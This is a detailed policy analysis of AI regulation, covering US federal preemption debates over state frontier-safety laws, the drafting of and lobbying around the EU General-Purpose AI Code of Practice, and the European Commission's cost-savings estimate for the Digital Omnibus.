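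This bill would not have reduced the burden on the largest developers. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, a judgment the Illinois auditor doesn't have to make. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

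The bill would also cover some laboratories that the states mostly exempt. Its full framework and audit duties would apply to laboratories with at least $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in such spending would have to publish a framework under the bill, but not under SB 53.

In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). By then, the House Science Committee had approved 11 bills carved out of the June draft. But the FRONTIER Act, which was in another committee, had not yet had a hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

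Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. On November 19, Trahan released a new outline under which the federal law would be a floor, so states could keep more protective laws and only weaker ones would be preempted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

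The National Governors Association set out its position three days after Trahan's outline. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee. This position leaves room for some preemption, because catastrophic risks from frontier models are national in scope and could therefore be left to Congress.

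Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and no speaker at the Washington conference confidently predicted a comprehensive one within a year.

### Uniformity or fewer duties

A federal floor would not end the patchwork, because states could still set stricter rules. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline and another state could choose 48 hours. A company that sincerely wants one national rule therefore has a good reason to oppose a floor. Its position on a strict national law that replaces state laws is better evidence of whether it wants uniformity or fewer duties, because such a law would make the rules uniform without relaxing them.

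| Proposal | Advocate who mainly wants one rule | Advocate who mainly wants fewer duties | Advocate who mainly wants stronger duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state laws, with no federal rules | Can accept it | Supports it | Opposes it |
| Strict federal law that replaces state laws | Supports it | Opposes it | May accept it |
| Federal floor | Objects that states can still differ | Opposes it if the floor is high | Supports it |

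By this test, the White House mostly wanted fewer duties. It called Utah's bill "unfixable," although the bill closely resembled California's law. An administration worried mainly about differences between state laws could have asked Utah to remove the parts that differed from California's, such as the child protection plan for chatbots.

CCIA's record is mixed. It used its 2025 estimates to support preemption without asking for federal safety rules in return, and Wagener objected to "unduly high regulatory burdens in particular states" as well as to inconsistency. In December 2026, Schruers said that the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." He also wanted lawmakers to define what an AI audit measures, perhaps with help from international standards bodies. Such a definition would be useful under state or federal law. CCIA was not among nine organizations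 that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but this does not show that CCIA opposed the bill.

Other companies and trade groups did accept duties in exchange for uniformity. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, which included audits and fines. OpenAI backed the Illinois audit law before calling for national rules, so it seems to want uniformity more than a light burden. But endorsing mandatory rules in general is easier than accepting a particular deadline or auditor.

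The same test applies to opponents of preemption. The labour federation AFL-CIO opposed any preemption of state authority over AI development, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports, so a stronger federal law would not have satisfied it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its sweeping preemption. Trahan's move to a federal floor came 16 days after her party won control of Congress, so bargaining power probably mattered more than any new evidence about compliance costs.

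A federal floor would also create some legal uncertainty. Suppose the federal law requires a short incident report within 72 hours and a state requires a much more detailed one within 15 days. A court or agency would have to decide whether the state's rule is "more protective", and whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole. Until then, careful companies will comply with both.

### The states' replies

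State legislators reply first that Congress has had years to act and has not. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill and plans to reintroduce it, told the Washington conference that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. The federal bills borrow heavily from the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which supports his point.

States are imperfect laboratories for testing audit requirements, because a developer that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law sells the same audited model in every other state. Congress could learn from Illinois whether the audit is feasible and what it costs, but it would struggle to learn whether the audit makes models safer without an unaudited version of the same model for comparison.

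The states' second reply is that a freeze would last too long. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators sent Congress a letter asking it to remove the preemption clause from the June draft. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. They also feared that technology companies would use the clause in court against other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

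Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, raised a related objection that the FRONTIER Act's preemption would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for licensed verification organizations would take years to develop. The bill's text supports the point about timing (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verification organization after the government first licensed one with the capacity to do the work, and the government can't license any until officials write the licensing rules. Congress could close this gap by keeping state audit laws in force until the federal system is running.

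Finally, states can reduce the patchwork themselves, as New York and Illinois did by copying much of California's law. Fiefia co-chairs a national task force of state lawmakers on AI policy, and told Pluribus News in 2025 that concern about differing laws was a reason for the task force to meet. Coordination has not removed every difference, since New York added a registration requirement and Illinois added an audit requirement. Companies must pay to meet both, but neither stops them from complying with California's law.

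## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Developers in the EU complained about the Code of Practice, which was meant to make the AI Act easier to comply with. They had no patchwork of frontier safety laws to complain about, because the Act applies to all member states.

### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

The AI Act states the duties of general-purpose AI developers in broad terms. Article 55, for example, requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, but doesn't specify how. The Code describes practical steps for doing so. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) count 40 measures in the final version, across chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

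Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act binds them either way. A signatory shows that it complies by following the Code's measures. Any other company has to persuade the Commission's AI Office that its own methods are good enough. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) expect this to take "extensive effort". Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty.

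The Code's cost is therefore only what it adds to the cost of complying with the Act. If a developer spends €5 million a year following the Code and could have met the Act's requirements another way for €4 million, the Code costs it €1 million a year. If the other way would have cost €6 million, the Code saves it €1 million a year. Few critics of the Code made this comparison.

### How the Commission had it written

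In September 2024, the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups. They published a first draft on November 14, a second around the turn of the year and a third on March 11, 2025. The Act required a finished Code by May 2, but the final text came out on July 10.

According to Marcelin and Apraxine, the Commission counted nearly 1,400 participants in the first round of drafting. Companies, academics, rights-holders and campaign groups could apply to take part. Participants commented in writing and attended working group meetings and plenaries. Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs.

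Participants had two weeks to comment on the 36-page *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs admitted that they had lacked time to work out many details, so some of the vagueness that companies objected to was there because the draft was unfinished.

### Objections from the first draft to the last

Industry groups wanted different things at the start. In a September 2024 Reuters report republished by ThePrint, a policy manager at CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the technology trade group CCIA, warned that a code that was "too narrow or too specific" would make innovation very difficult. ACT (2024), another technology trade group, responded to the first draft by asking for templates and clearly defined relief for small firms. Templates are very specific, but both requests could be met if the templates covered only paperwork and left companies free to choose their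 safety methods. The chairs could not satisfy both groups just by adding or removing detail.

The chairs themselves wrote in the first draft that no measure should impose a burden "excessive in relation to the end sought". They also asked participants how burdensome it would be to publish safety reports, given that many companies already published model cards.

The second draft was more detailed and met more resistance. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft also argued that it went beyond the AI Act.

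The chairs said in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had concentrated on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code. Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act*, welcomed several of the changes, including less duplicated work for models derived from earlier ones. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, other industry bodies found that "serious issues remain" and singled out copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments. The US government's mission to the EU also objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission in April.

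In late May, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met an official from the office of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. According to minutes quoted in *US tech giants ask European Commission for 'simplest possible' AI code* (Kroet, 2025), the companies asked for a code "as simple as possible" to avoid "redundant reporting and unnecessary administrative burden". They also wanted more time to comply and a text that stayed within the scope of the Act. The request for simplicity is a complaint about paperwork, but the request about scope could mean removing safety work as well.

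Ten trade associations, including CCIA Europe and Allied for Startups, objected in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* to mandatory third parties in risk assessments, complex notification and reporting requirements, and some of the copyright measures. Of these, only the notification and reporting requirements are mainly paperwork. The associations did not estimate what any of these would cost.

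On the day the Commission published the final Code, CCIA Europe said that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Its statement, *AI Act* (2025), concedes that the safety measures had become clearer, but calls them overly prescriptive, "for example, with respect to external evaluations". It also claims that signatories would be worse off than companies that didn't sign. By then the chief executives of several large European companies had asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the Code.

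CCIA Europe's complaint about timing was fair. The duties were due to apply in about three weeks, on August 2, but the Commission had still not published its guidelines on which companies the rules covered.

### What the drafters cut, kept and loosened

The table shows how five requirements changed from the first draft to the final Code and sorts each change by the kind of cost it mainly affects.

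| Requirement | First draft | Later change | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | One set for the AI Office and another for companies that build on the model | A single form, with the AI Office's part supplied on request | Less paperwork |
| Outside evaluation | Independent expert testing before release, as appropriate | Exemptions for models similar to one already accepted as safe, or if no qualified evaluator can be found | Less substantive cost |
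| List of systemic risks | Six, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination became optional in the third draft | Less substantive cost |
| Forecasts of dangerous capabilities | Best-effort estimates of when they will arrive | Kept, but companies may give ranges and use shared forecasts | Clarification |
| Responsibility for risk | Assigned at executive and board level | Four defined roles, with resources for each | More paperwork, with new uncertainty |

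The documentation form is the clearest example of a change that reduced paperwork without reducing safety work. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the form so that a company could record everything in one place. Under the final Code, the AI Office must state a legal basis when it requests the information, and open-source developers are exempt from this documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

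Outside evaluation was the most contested safety measure. The European think tank interface (2025) called mandatory assessment before release "fiercely contested" and argued that it was vital to the integrity of companies' safety processes. The companies had a reasonable legal argument, because Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, but a company that tests its own model has an interest in passing it.

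The drafters kept the measure but added exemptions. The exemption for similar models follows the first draft's idea that a model needs less scrutiny if it can do no more than models already in safe use. This saves money where another test would probably find nothing new. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator is more worrying, because it gives them little reason to look hard. Illinois dealt with the same shortage by postponing its audits for a year, which keeps the duty in place and gives auditors a reason to enter the market.

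The change to the risk list also reduced companies' work. The six risks in the first draft were cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft added a category of risks that companies only had to consider, and the third moved discrimination into it. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, objected that privacy had also become optional and that environmental risk had disappeared.

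Parliament's negotiators objected as well. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, met the AI Office's experts in March and told Fortune (2025) that he saw room for improvement. He later said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final text. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's August 2026 list of large-scale harms that the most advanced developers must address included threats to fundamental rights, weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation. The list did not include automated AI research as a separate item.

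The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to estimate when their models will become dangerous, despite the objection that these estimates are valuable to competitors and spies as well as regulators. It lets companies give probability distributions, draw on estimates made jointly with other developers, and treat statements about future plans as subject to change. It also applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to what they submit.

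The change to the publication requirements is harder to classify. The first draft had companies publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Under the final safety chapter, companies publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Andrews reports that after the final text appeared, Benifei and other members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute and provisions on assessing and mitigating risk to be weakened. The change saves hardly any paperwork, because publishing a finished report takes little staff time and companies have to write the summaries. It does more to protect trade secrets, and it leaves researchers and journalists with less detail for checking a company's claims.

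Many objections to the Code had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on datasets obtained from others with a weaker duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Another copyright provision became stricter. The first draft only encouraged companies to set up a procedure for copyright complaints, but CCIA Europe lists complaint handling among the burdensome new measures in the final text. A company that called the whole Code too burdensome may have been concerned mainly about copyright, which weaker safety testing would not have addressed.

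### Who had access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence, accused the Commission in April 2025 of giving technology companies "structural advantages". Their report relies on interviews with participants and on leaked lobbying papers.

The groups' best evidence is the unequal access to meetings. Model developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, and nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list (15) were American. About 350 other organisations were not invited. At the larger meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for one another's, but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Several sources said they never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, which the organisers had promised to share. Civil society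 groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft.

The investigators also found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change.

The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second statement is hard to defend. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a legal note from the European Audiovisual Observatory, which has no stake in the dispute, also records a workshop for model developers on October 23, 2024.

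Separate meetings don't prove that the companies got an improper advantage. The Code was written for them, and they know best what a test costs or whether a deadline is feasible. Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers, which was true if one counts organisations. But nobody else can check cost claims that regulators hear in a closed meeting, and publishing the minutes would have cost very little.

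It is also hard to tell what effect the lobbying had. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated, and the third draft took the position they wanted. But the chairs may have reached that position independently. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much less capable software can discriminate on a large scale, so discrimination may not qualify. CDT considers that reading of the Act too narrow, but whether the reading is correct doesn't depend on who argued for it.

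The allegations grew more serious as the Code neared completion. In June, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the nonprofit The Future Society, wrote that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text. The Future Society has published its own estimate of compliance costs. In July, the members of Parliament complained that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. Late access matters more than an early workshop because nobody else has time to respond. The two campaign groups had meanwhile complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest among the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). One of the consultants, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. A professor of public management whom the groups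 consulted said that such ties aren't necessarily a conflict of interest but could still be problematic.

### Three more employees

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, is one of the few people to quantify the burden. He concluded in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that a large company would need at most one additional program manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with nearly all the provisions on systemic risk. He allowed that the figure might be somewhat higher, but "certainly not several dozen".

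Assuming each of the three costs $400,000 a year, the total is $1.2 million, which is 0.24% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 12% for one that takes in $10 million. Brundage accordingly stressed that his view depended on the systemic-risk rules applying only to a few large companies.

His estimate is an informed judgment, not a measurement. It covers only the added cost of complying with the Code, because he assumed that the company was already taking reasonable steps to assess and reduce major risks. He left out copyright and did not consult a lawyer. He reviewed the second draft, and later versions were mostly simpler, so the final safety chapter probably requires no more staff than he estimated.

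Brundage made one exception, for the second draft's numerical target for elicitation. Elicitation is the work of drawing out everything a model can do so that a test doesn't underestimate it. For the most severe risks, the engineering hours spent on elicitation had to average 75% of those spent on the company's largest project unrelated to safety. If 200 engineers were building the next model, 150 would have to work on elicitation. Brundage thought companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or drastically cut their other work, and he recommended deleting the target. The chairs built the third draft from commitments and measures, without a separate layer of numerical indicators.

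Brundage's burden objection was much better than most of the trade groups' objections. He named the provision, showed the arithmetic and explained that the drafters had probably misunderstood how large a single project at these companies can be. He also said that the rest was affordable.

His second complaint was about duplicated paperwork. Companies already publish system cards that cover much of what the Code asks for, and he could not tell from the second draft whether they could submit those or would have to rewrite the same information in a slightly different form. He wanted the EU to accept public documents with short supplements. He feared that otherwise safety staff would spend their time on documentation and safety would get a bad name inside the companies. He also suggested that outside assessors could work at a company for a week every few months and report to the EU themselves,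 replacing some of the paperwork with direct inspection.

### What prior practice says about incremental cost

Brundage's low figure depends on how much of the Code companies were already following, and they were already following a considerable part of it. The chairs based the first draft partly on the voluntary commitments that developers had made in Seoul, and the twelve safety policies that METR counted cover much of the same material. A company that follows such a policy already does most of the work the Code requires.

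However, published policies are an imperfect guide to what companies do. A company may promise a test that its staff later shorten or skip, and two companies can describe very different amounts of work in the same words. Anyone who compares the Code with these documents will therefore tend to overestimate existing practice and underestimate what the Code adds, most of all for the companies with the weakest practices.

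A company can also drop a voluntary practice. Before the Code, a developer that paid outsiders to test each new model could stop as soon as it learned that a competitor was about to release a better one. A signatory has to run the tests unless an exemption applies. It could withdraw from the Code, but it would still have to satisfy the AI Act another way. Most of the requirement's burden and benefit may come in the few weeks when a company would like to skip the tests.

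The Code can also become more demanding without being amended. It requires a company's safety framework to be "state-of-the-art", so when leading developers find better ways to test models, other companies may have to adopt them. A company whose practices matched the Code in 2025 and have not changed since could face an incremental cost in 2027. The safety chapter limits this by letting companies use alternative methods that are at least as safe and reuse assessments that are still appropriate.

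### Who signed

On August 1, 2025, the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Of the six companies that had asked in May for a code "as simple as possible", five signed and Meta refused.

Google signed the code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness, Reuters reports in *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns*. These warnings are more useful than a general complaint about burden because outsiders can check them, for instance by seeing whether Google's models reach Europe later than other markets. Microsoft also signed,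 but said that the Act "would benefit from simplification", Silicon Canals reports.

Meta's Joel Kaplan said that the Code's over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe", according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). His verdict is weak evidence about the final text, because Nemitz and Oueslati say that Meta had announced in February, before the third draft appeared, that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory says that Meta was then refusing to sign without significant changes, which is more reasonable. Either way, Meta remained bound by the duties in the Act that the Code explains.

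The signatures are evidence against CCIA Europe's claim that signatories would be at a disadvantage. Companies with large legal departments compared the two routes, and most chose the Code. They may have had other reasons to sign, such as their reputation, good relations with the regulator, or the lenient treatment given to early signatories. ANSA (2025) reports that the AI Office would regard early signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not implement everything at once. But a company that expected the Code to cost far more than its own method of compliance would probably not have signed.

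The signatures don't show that the Act itself is cheap to comply with. Compliance proves that a rule was feasible, but a company may comply with a very expensive rule if leaving the European market would cost it more. Chatham House concludes that technology companies complain but mostly try to comply in the end, and Nemitz and Oueslati describe the same pattern as a strategy. They cite Google, which first said it could not handle requests under Europe's right to be forgotten and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

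### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the salaries of Brundage's three employees.

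Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision before that date as "very cooperative". Two days before that period ended, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its work matched the Code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Industry fought external evaluations harder than any other safety measure, and the answers could show how often developers use the exemptions from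 them.

Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. Publishing the summary is one of the basic duties, which apply to developers well below the frontier. These companies may have found it too expensive, feared copyright lawsuits, not realised that the Act covered them, or ignored a rule that nobody was yet enforcing. Only the expense would support a compliance-burden argument, and the number of missing summaries doesn't show which reasons applied.

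Companies still don't know exactly what some measures require. On October 28, 2026, more than 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of a single commitment, the one on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The first draft of the Code covered this in two short paragraphs about executives and the board. The final version has companies divide the work into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study examines how to interpret these terms, which it identifies as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. Developers spent their first months under enforcement without this guidance, which would have cost little to provide earlier. The checklist should reduce their costs from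 legal uncertainty, provided that the AI Office accepts a company that follows it as compliant.

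## The EU Digital Omnibus and its savings estimate

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. These systems include software for recruitment, credit scoring and education, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Six days earlier, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed the rules by a year or more. The European Commission justified the change partly with an estimate of what businesses would save, and published its calculations.

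### How simplification became law

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on Europe's declining competitiveness. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises his argument that accumulating rules raise compliance costs and keep new firms out of markets. The Commission then set out to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2030. It proposed ten omnibus packages in 2025, each amending several laws, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a critical paper from the Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank.

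In July 2025, 46 chief executives of European companies signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and on the duties for general-purpose models, which were then a month away. In October, national leaders in the European Council also called for "further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital law.

The Commission published its proposal on November 19, 2025. The high-risk rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were ready, or twelve months after for AI inside regulated products. The deadlines were December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the link to standards and fixed the start dates at those two deadlines. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies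 not to count on a further extension.

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software and 12 months for AI inside products, because the rules for those products weren't due until August 2027. A study by Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė for Parliament's internal market committee puts the second delay at 24 months, but its own timeline shows the 2027 date. The chief executives got between half and two-thirds of the pause they wanted for high-risk systems, and none for general-purpose models.

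### What changed for frontier developers

| Change | Whom it mainly affects | Effect on frontier model oversight |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties postponed | Companies that sell or use AI for hiring, lending, education or regulated products | None, unless a frontier developer sells such a system |
| AI Office supervises more systems | Developers that build products on their own general-purpose models, and very large platforms | More central oversight of the products |
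| Existing generators get until December 2, 2026 to mark their output as AI-made | Developers of text, image, audio and video generators | Little, since the duty concerns deception, not catastrophic risk |
| AI literacy duty softened | Every company that develops or uses AI | Little |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Developers and users of image and video generators | A new restriction, unrelated to catastrophic risk |

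The Omnibus did not postpone any of frontier developers' safety duties, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. Citing the Omnibus as proof that the EU gave up on frontier safety therefore overstates the case.

The pause may have failed for general-purpose models partly because their developers already had a detailed compliance guide, the Code of Practice, although it came late. Makers of high-risk systems had no finished standards to follow.

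One proposed change did concern the Code. The Commission wanted to delete its own power to approve a code of practice by a formal act and give it general validity across the EU. Companies can sign the present Code without such an act, so the deletion would make little difference to those that have signed.

The AI Office's wider role could matter more. Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists it among the main changes. The Commission expected the office to take on at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models, plus up to 100 inside large platforms, and estimated it would need 53 more staff. If those hires come late, officials who check frontier models may have to spend time on chatbots and search engines instead. This seems the most likely way for the Omnibus to weaken frontier oversight, though the cause would be understaffing rather than the changed duties.

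### Who lobbied for what

Business groups agreed that the high-risk rules should start later but disagreed about how to set the date. SME United, an association of small firms, wanted the start date tied to the standards. Two telecommunications groups, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates and named December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, the dates that became law.

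This match is weak evidence of CCIA Europe's influence, because the Commission had already proposed both dates as its final deadlines. It also doesn't reveal the group's motive. CCIA Europe may have wanted these dates because fixed deadlines reduce uncertainty and make planning easier, or because they were the latest on offer. The group also asked for a year to start marking the output of existing AI generators, but the Commission had proposed six months and lawmakers allowed four.

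Other business organisations had more success. In March 2026 they complained about overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law, and asked for AI requirements in already regulated sectors to be moved into those sectors' own laws. The final law removes AI in machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had also criticised the drafting of the Code, compared the wider digital package with technology companies' lobbying papers and called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The Delors Centre cites that comparison, along with reports that Meta had met members of three right-wing groups in Parliament 38 times by January 2026. It concludes that far-right parties, big technology companies and the US government were pushing the changes.

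The committee vote on the AI proposal does not fit that conclusion well. Parliament's two lead committees approved their version by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the lawmakers in charge came from the centre-right and liberal groups. An EU advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society also broadly supported the proposal. The package contained a separate, more contested proposal on data protection, and Meta's meetings may have been mostly about that. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė relay reports that US officials dismissed the package and tied tariff relief to weakening the EU's platform laws, which the Omnibus did not change.

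Niestadt reports that in the Commission's call for evidence, small firms asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance "rather than legal changes", while several business representatives wanted a new timetable.

### The estimate, item by item

The Commission estimated that the AI measures would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. Niestadt's figure of up to €429.5 million is the top of the same range, excluding savings for public authorities.

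The Commission calculated five items in the staff working document that contains the estimate, although it concedes in the same document that there are "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the existing Act, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

| Measure | Commission's calculation | Yearly saving | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Duty softened |
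| Postpone high-risk rules until standards exist | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Postponed to fixed dates |
| Move supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million | AI Office's role widened |
| Lighter documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| End registration of systems exempt from high-risk rules | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million | Simplified registration kept |

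Small mid-caps are companies with fewer than 750 employees that are too big to count as small or medium-sized. The items add up to about €0.1 million less than the Commission's total, probably because of rounding. The literacy duty and the delay make up about 98% of the total, so the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on those two figures.

#### AI literacy: €1,000 per firm

The number of firms comes from official statistics, but the €1,000 figure is an assumption. The EU has about 1.65 million enterprises with ten or more employees, and 13.5% of them used AI, which gives 222,750 firms.

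The savings estimate is loosely based on a survey of AI Pact signatories, which received 44 responses. The Commission ran the survey to collect evidence on costs from firms that had already begun to comply. The questions were multiple-choice, and respondents chose which sections to answer. Of those who answered the section on AI literacy, 54% said they had spent extra because they couldn't tell what the literacy duty required, although they were already training staff before the duty existed.

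The percentages reported for the cost amounts are consistent with 36 responses. Thirteen firms put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, six at €10,000 to €50,000, one at €50,000 to €100,000, and three at more than €100,000. The other 13 apparently gave no amount. The average is about €17,000 a year if we use the midpoint of each band, €100,000 for the top band, and zero for the firms that gave no amount. Multiplied by 222,750 firms, that would be a saving of €3.8 billion a year.

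The Commission sensibly didn't do this, because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and have more staff to train, and many firms would train people without a legal duty. It therefore suggested that the duty might cost "on average up to EUR 1 000 per company". But it did not explain why it chose €1,000 rather than €300 or €3,000, which would change the saving to €67 million or €668 million. The final table omits the words "up to" and uses the maximum as the estimate.

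The estimate may also be too low, because the Commission left out firms with fewer than ten employees that use AI, even though the duty covered them. The cost to each may be small, but the EU has more than 24 million firms of that size.

#### Delay: a 34% cost increase

The saving from delay depends on how much more compliance would cost without standards. A firm that follows an official standard can presume that it complies, and can sometimes assess its own system instead of paying an outside body. Without a standard, it has to work out its own method and defend it.

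The Commission started from its 2021 impact assessment, which put the maximum cost of the high-risk rules at €100–500 million a year plus about €100 million for verification. It then used the AI Pact survey to estimate that missing standards would raise this by 34% on average. It did not show how it reached 34%, but the answers can be combined to give that number. In the survey, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. Using 80% for the top band and the midpoints of the other two:

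(0.20 × 80%) + (0.1333 × 65%) + (0.2667 × 35%) = 34%

This is a reconstruction, but it matches exactly. If it is right, the Commission counted the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57% and the annual saving from €68–204 million to roughly €113–340 million.

The higher figure may not be more accurate. Firms that gave no answer may have expected little change, or may not have known. Counting "more than 80%" as 80% makes the average too low if some firms expected their costs to double. But these forecasts came from firms that stood to gain from a delay. The Commission also applied their answers to the whole market, although it had adjusted the literacy answers downward because the sample contained too many large companies.

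Both numbers are based on answers from very few firms. The percentages are consistent only with a total of 15 or 30 answers among the 44 responses. So either nine or 18 companies gave a figure, and the Commission used it to adjust a cost of up to €600 million a year.

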